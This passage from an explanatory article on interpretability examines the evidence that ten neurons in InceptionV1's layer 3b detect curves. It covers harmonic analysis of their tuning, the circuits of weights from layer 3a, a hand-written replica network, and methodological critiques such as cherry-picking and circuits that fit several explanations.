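The first harmonic ($\omega = 1$) completes one cycle as the curve rotates 360 degrees, so it distinguishes all orientations. The second is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance, and the fourth accounts for most of the rest.

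A Fourier decomposition can describe any periodic response, including noise, so Fel and colleagues compared the result with a null baseline. They kept the first harmonic of the input to the block, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed this through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each carried only 0.04% of the variance. The real values were 470 and 314 times higher. Because the block is active at every orientation, its output is a linear function of its input. It can't create harmonics by switching on and off, so the higher harmonics must come from the network.

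The comparison with random noise shows that the harmonics are real, but it doesn't explain what they mean. Noise spreads its energy over hundreds of harmonics, so almost any smooth response would concentrate more of its energy in a few. Comparing the neurons with a family of ordinary bump-shaped responses is more informative. If every neuron follows the first formula above, one can calculate each harmonic's share of the energy directly, and the shares don't depend on the number or spacing of the neurons.

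| Share of variance (%) | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Output of the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic plus matched noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neurons computing max(0, cos(θ − θ₀) − 0.71) | 46 | 31 | 16 | 5 |

The bumps come close to the raw response, although the formula has only one adjustable number, which was chosen to make the neurons fire within 45 degrees. This means that harmonics of about this size would appear in any layer whose neurons have bumps of about this width. It doesn't prove that the neurons follow the formula, since the real ones vary in strength and width. A companion article by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describes the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. The simpler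 explanation is that narrow bumps need several harmonics to describe them.

Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain curve neurons whose responses supposedly repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Their paper cites the 2020 article on equivariance for these neurons, but that article's examples of 180-degree repetition are edge and line detectors. The companion article instead cites a catalogue of the network's first five layers. Gorton's crosscoder result is also evidence against such neurons in 3b. The nearest match is the echoes in conv2d2 and 3a, but these are weak secondary responses, and a neuron that repeated every 180 degrees would respond equally to opposite orientations.

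### What "reading from" a manifold adds

The curve manifold is a loop in a 480-dimensional space, with one dimension for each neuron in layer 3b. A neuron's tuning curve is the loop's coordinate along that neuron's axis. The loop closes because a curve rotated through 360 degrees is the same curve again. The loop is made up of the neurons' responses, so it can't be their input, which comes from the layer below.

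The block adds a more compact description and shows that the orientations in the gaps between the neurons' peaks belong to the same continuous structure as those at the peaks. On this view, 3b has no definite number of curve detectors, because one can choose a direction that peaks almost anywhere on the loop.

Fel and colleagues argue that there are multiple autoencoder features because of the method, not because of a property of the network. That is reasonable for Gorton's features, but not for the ten neurons, whose separate bumps appear in the joint tuning curve without any autoencoder. The neurons are also not an arbitrary choice of axes, because the network applies ReLU to each one separately.

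"Reading from" would have a literal meaning between layers. Since

$$\cos(\theta - \theta_0) = \cos\theta_0 \cos\theta + \sin\theta_0 \sin\theta$$

a neuron could produce its bump from just two quantities in the layer below, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, with weights that depend on its preferred orientation. To show that 3b works this way, one would have to find the loop in 3a and follow the weights from there. Another test would be to move 3b's activations along the loop and check whether 4a responds as if the curve in the image had rotated. Fel and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on SDXL, an image generator, where moving along a block's manifold changed the shape of a pretzel, but they report none for the curves in InceptionV1.

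## What the tuning curves show about mechanism

The network computes a neuron's response to an image by combining the outputs of earlier neurons according to its weights. A tuning curve doesn't show these steps, so researchers also had to examine the weights to find out how a curve detector works.

### Four claims and seven arguments

Cammarata and colleagues suspected that people who argue about whether a neuron "detects curves" often have different claims in mind. They made four claims and supported each with different evidence.

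| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The neurons respond to curves, not to something that tends to accompany curves | Feature visualization and attribution drawings |
| Generality | They respond to many kinds of curve, across radii, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
| Purity | They have no meaningful second function | Photographs sorted by hand at different activation levels, with attribution |
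| Family | Together they cover all orientations | Joint tuning curves |

The sweeps are therefore presented as evidence for generality, not causality, though they could have supported both. If an experimenter rotates a drawn arc and changes nothing else, only the rotation can explain a change in the response. But "causality" here means only that curves in the image make the neuron fire. It doesn't cover how the network computes the response from the image, or whether the response affects the network's final classification.

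Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four concern behaviour: feature visualization, photographs, drawn curves and joint tuning. The other three concern weights: how earlier neurons produce the curve detector's response, how later neurons use it, and whether a person who understands the algorithm can write weights that do the same job. None is specific to curves, and Olah and colleagues offer them as a toolkit for testing what a neuron detects.

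### How layer 3a excites and inhibits a curve detector

The curve detectors in 3b get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in 3a. Leaving out the intermediate step in the 5×5 branch, one can write the pre-activation of a 3b neuron at position $p$ as

$$z(p) = b + \sum_c \sum_d w_c(d)\, a_c(p + d)$$

Here $c$ runs over the neurons of 3a, $d$ runs over the 25 positions in the window, and $a_c$ is the activation of neuron $c$. Each pair of neurons therefore has 25 weights, which can be drawn as a 5×5 picture. When the 3a neuron fires at a given position, it excites the 3b neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

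When a 3a and a 3b curve detector prefer similar orientations, the positive weights between them form a curve, surrounded by small negative or near-zero weights. The 3b neuron thus adds up evidence for short curves at positions along a longer one. If the 3a neuron prefers a slightly different orientation, the weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where its orientation fits better. 3a curve detectors that prefer the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve. The whole pattern rotates with the 3b neuron's preferred orientation.

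These weights explain why a curve facing the wrong way pushes 3b:379 further below zero than a patch without a curve does. The curve excites the early detectors that inhibit the neuron. The same inhibition probably removes the echoes, the weak responses to opposite curves that are present in 3a but absent in 3b. In the formula used earlier for a neuron with an echo, the response was 2.29 at the preferred orientation and 0.29 at the opposite one. If a 3b neuron adds the output of an early detector facing its own way and subtracts that of one facing the opposite way, its preferred curve produces 2.29 − 0.29 = 2, and the opposite curve produces −2, which ReLU turns into zero.

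A tuning curve alone cannot distinguish a neuron that is inhibited by opposite curves from one that gets no input from them, because both would show zero after ReLU.

But the account is incomplete. Although Olah and colleagues found nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, they also report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Small weights can add up, so a hundred connections, each a hundredth as strong as the main one, could together equal it.

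The 4a neurons that take input from the curve detectors combine them in the arrangement one would expect for the more complex shapes these neurons detect. This is evidence that the network uses the curve information, evidence that no sweep of a 3b neuron could provide.

### A curve detector written by hand

*Curve Circuits* traced the curve detectors' connections back to the pixels. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how Cammarata and colleagues drew what each earlier neuron contributes to a later one, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, and mapped the main connections between the families. The sequence starts with Gabor filters, which have small striped patterns and respond to an edge at one angle. These combine into rough "proto-lines", then into lines and early curves, and then into the curves of 3b. At each stage, the positive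 weights follow the tangent of the shape that the later neuron detects.

The researchers then tested their understanding by building artificial versions of the neuron families in a network whose weights they set by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1. The network has around 50,000 parameters, but most families consist of rotated copies of one neuron, which reduces the amount to work out by a factor of about 50.

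The artificial neurons in the hand-written network respond approximately as the natural ones do to the same drawn curves, across a range of radii and orientations. But they lack the natural neurons' robustness to colour and texture, which Cammarata and colleagues included in their definition of generality.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let $e_d$ be the evidence for a curve with a dark inside and $e_l$ the evidence for one with a light inside, and compare two invented neurons with the same threshold $t$:

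$$r_1 = \max(0,\; e_d + e_l - t) \qquad r_2 = \max(0,\; e_d - t)$$

If every drawing in the sweep is a dark disc on a light background, $e_l$ is always zero and the two neurons have identical heat maps. A white plate on a dark table would excite only $r_1$. Adding light discs to the sweep would show the difference.

The match between the artificial and natural neurons shows that the proposed algorithm is *sufficient* for roughly the right tuning on drawn curves. InceptionV1 could still use a different algorithm, or combine this one with others. Rabiza takes the match to show that the researchers' decomposition accurately reflects how the original circuit is organized, which goes too far if the match is the only evidence. The stronger evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm is that its own weights have the predicted pattern. The hand-written network adds to this evidence by showing that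 such a pattern can produce the tuning.

The missing robustness probably comes from connections that the hand-written network leaves out or simplifies. While working on *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata studied how the shape neurons gradually incorporate neurons for texture and other cosmetic properties. The easily described part of the circuit, which assembles short curves into longer ones, may therefore be only some of what makes a curve detector work on photographs.

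### Tuned transistors and selective neurons

A neuron can have a clear tuning curve for a property that has little to do with its role. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip whose workings engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running three video games and treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron's "spike". Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of pixels on the screen, even though none of them was directly related to that brightness.

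This is a serious warning about tuning curves, but it applies less directly to the sweeps. The transistors were running whole games, so the brightness of a pixel changed along with much else, whereas a sweep varies only one or two properties of the image. InceptionV1 also processes each image independently, so the previous image can't influence the response. Changing the orientation of the drawn curve therefore does cause the response of 3b:379 to change. The warning still applies to claims about what the neuron contributes to the network.

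Removing a part and seeing what stops working doesn't settle the question either. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 of them stopped all three games, removing any of 1,565 had no effect, and some removals stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations that many programs use, so it would be absurd to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" because only that game stops without them. Similarly, if a network became worse at recognizing clocks without its curve detectors, that wouldn't make them clock detectors.

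Jonas and Kording also discuss a demanding standard for understanding part of a system: a person should be able to describe its inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough to replace it with an entirely synthetic part. The hand-written curve neurons are an attempt at such a part. To meet this standard, they would have to match the originals on drawn curves and also supply layer 4a with the input it needs for photographs, where colour and texture matter.

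In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) object more generally to explaining networks through single neurons. They warn that visualizations encourage people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. They give the example of a neuron that responds to random noise resembling television static. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal input could produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that excites it.

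Picture and behaviour match well for the curve detectors, because the optimized images, the photographs and the drawings all indicate that these neurons respond to curves. The evidence that they have a defined part in the task is weaker and comes mainly from their connections to 4a. It is doubtful that they are representative, since they make up only ten of the 480 neurons in 3b.

Much of the debate about single neurons concerns class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one category of image than to others. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) examines whether class-selective neurons are necessary or sufficient for a network to work. It also cites neuroscience findings that raise doubts about whether a population of cells needs selective members to represent information accurately. Orientation tuning differs from class selectivity, so results about one don't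 transfer directly to the other, but the same question applies to both. A tuning curve shows that a neuron is selective for orientation, but it would take a further experiment to show that the network depends on that selectivity.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete description of a network's behaviour may fit several mechanisms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one as if it were a whole network.

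They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. When they instead started from just two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 perfect matches.

One criticism is that researchers often write as if there were only one correct circuit, as in the phrase "the curve circuit" in *Curve Circuits*. The criticism is fair, because the hand-written network shows that different weights can produce similar tuning.

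Still, the XOR result doesn't make the evidence from weights arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network and checked whether the rest still gave the right answer. Olah and colleagues read the connections between neurons in two adjacent layers, and those connections exist whichever explanation one prefers. Researchers do still choose which small weights to ignore and what to call the neurons. A proposed mechanism for the curve detectors also has to satisfy many more conditions than one for an XOR network. It has to fit ten heat maps and the responses to photographs, while the XOR inputs have only four combinations apart from added noise. In the small networks, training on more tasks at once reduced the number of valid explanations, up to about four tasks, but usually left more than one.

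Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if they only need to predict or control the network, or could require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. The evidence for curve detectors fits the second suggestion fairly well, because the seven arguments in *Zoom In* use different methods. These methods aren't fully independent, though, since the same group chose and interpreted them all.

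*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a way to examine the mechanism behind different parts of a heat map, by removing weights from an image network while preserving one unit's responses to a chosen set of images. The paper applies this method to a unit called conv4:53, using 90-degree arcs with different radii and orientations. The method kept separate sets of weights for arcs at different orientations, but a shared set for arcs with the same orientation and different radii. The unit's heat map alone could not show this difference between its orientation and radius axes. The result is for a different unit from 3b:379, but one could run the same test on the 3b curve detectors.

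Researchers can also choose the parts of a circuit in different ways. *Curve Circuits* uses individual neurons, whereas the features that Gorton found can each combine several neurons. A circuit diagram of these features would differ from one of neurons, although both would describe the same weights. Using the curve manifold as the basic unit would produce a third diagram. These diagrams need not conflict, but each leaves out different details.

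### Hand-picked examples

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks, has no agreed standard for checking its claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right. The paper also lists cherry-picking among the field's pitfalls and cites a 2023 critique by the researcher Stephen Casper.

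Casper argued that a large network contains so many neurons and weights that a researcher can always find some that seem to form a sensible circuit. *Zoom In* presents a few such circuits without correcting for the number of possibilities. Casper also objected that the field studies easy tasks whose mechanisms people can readily guess, and relies on expert labour that won't scale to large models. But he singled out the curve work as unusually thorough, and thought it left little plausible doubt about how that part of the network operates.

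Cherry-picking is a weak objection to the claim that these ten neurons detect curves, because Olah and colleagues report the same pattern of weights for every pair of early and full curve detectors with similar orientations, not only for the pair they illustrate. It is a stronger objection to the idea that a typical neuron is as easy to understand, since curves are unusually convenient to study. In 2020 the group estimated that it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with much better coverage in the early layers. That is far more than a few selected examples, but it is the researchers' own estimate and leaves most of the network unexplained.

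Cammarata and colleagues point out that detecting curves across a wide variety of natural images is difficult and arguably unsolved in classical computer vision. The hand-written network gives some support both to this view and to the view that the task is easy. People could work out how to assemble a curve from lines and write the weights themselves, but their version lacked robustness, which is the hard part of detecting curves in photographs.

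Lan and colleagues recommend comparing results with a baseline such as a network with random weights, as Pospisil and colleagues did for AlexNet. The same comparison for the curve sweeps would show how much of the tuning comes from training and how much from the network's design.

### Curve detectors in other networks

The findings about 3b are more likely to reflect something general about learning from images if unrelated networks learn the same neurons with the same connections. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ considerably in depth and design. Networks trained on Places365 also have curve detectors.

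They call this evidence anecdotal and say a more convincing case would take two steps. The first is to characterize several features carefully in many networks, to rule out different features that merely respond to similar images. The second is to find matching neurons across several layers and check that the same pattern of weights connects them. Examples of curve detectors in four networks don't complete even the first step.

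Cammarata and colleagues planned to publish their work on curves in three parts, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. The first two became *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits*. The series page lists no article comparing curve neurons across models.

Such a comparison would need more than tuning curves. The vision transformer's curve features also cover the full circle of orientations. But a transformer combines information from different parts of an image mainly through a mechanism called attention, rather than by sliding a 5×5 window over the layer below, so it may produce similar tuning in a different way. To find out, researchers would need to trace how the transformer's earlier layers produce those features, as *Curve Circuits* did for InceptionV1.
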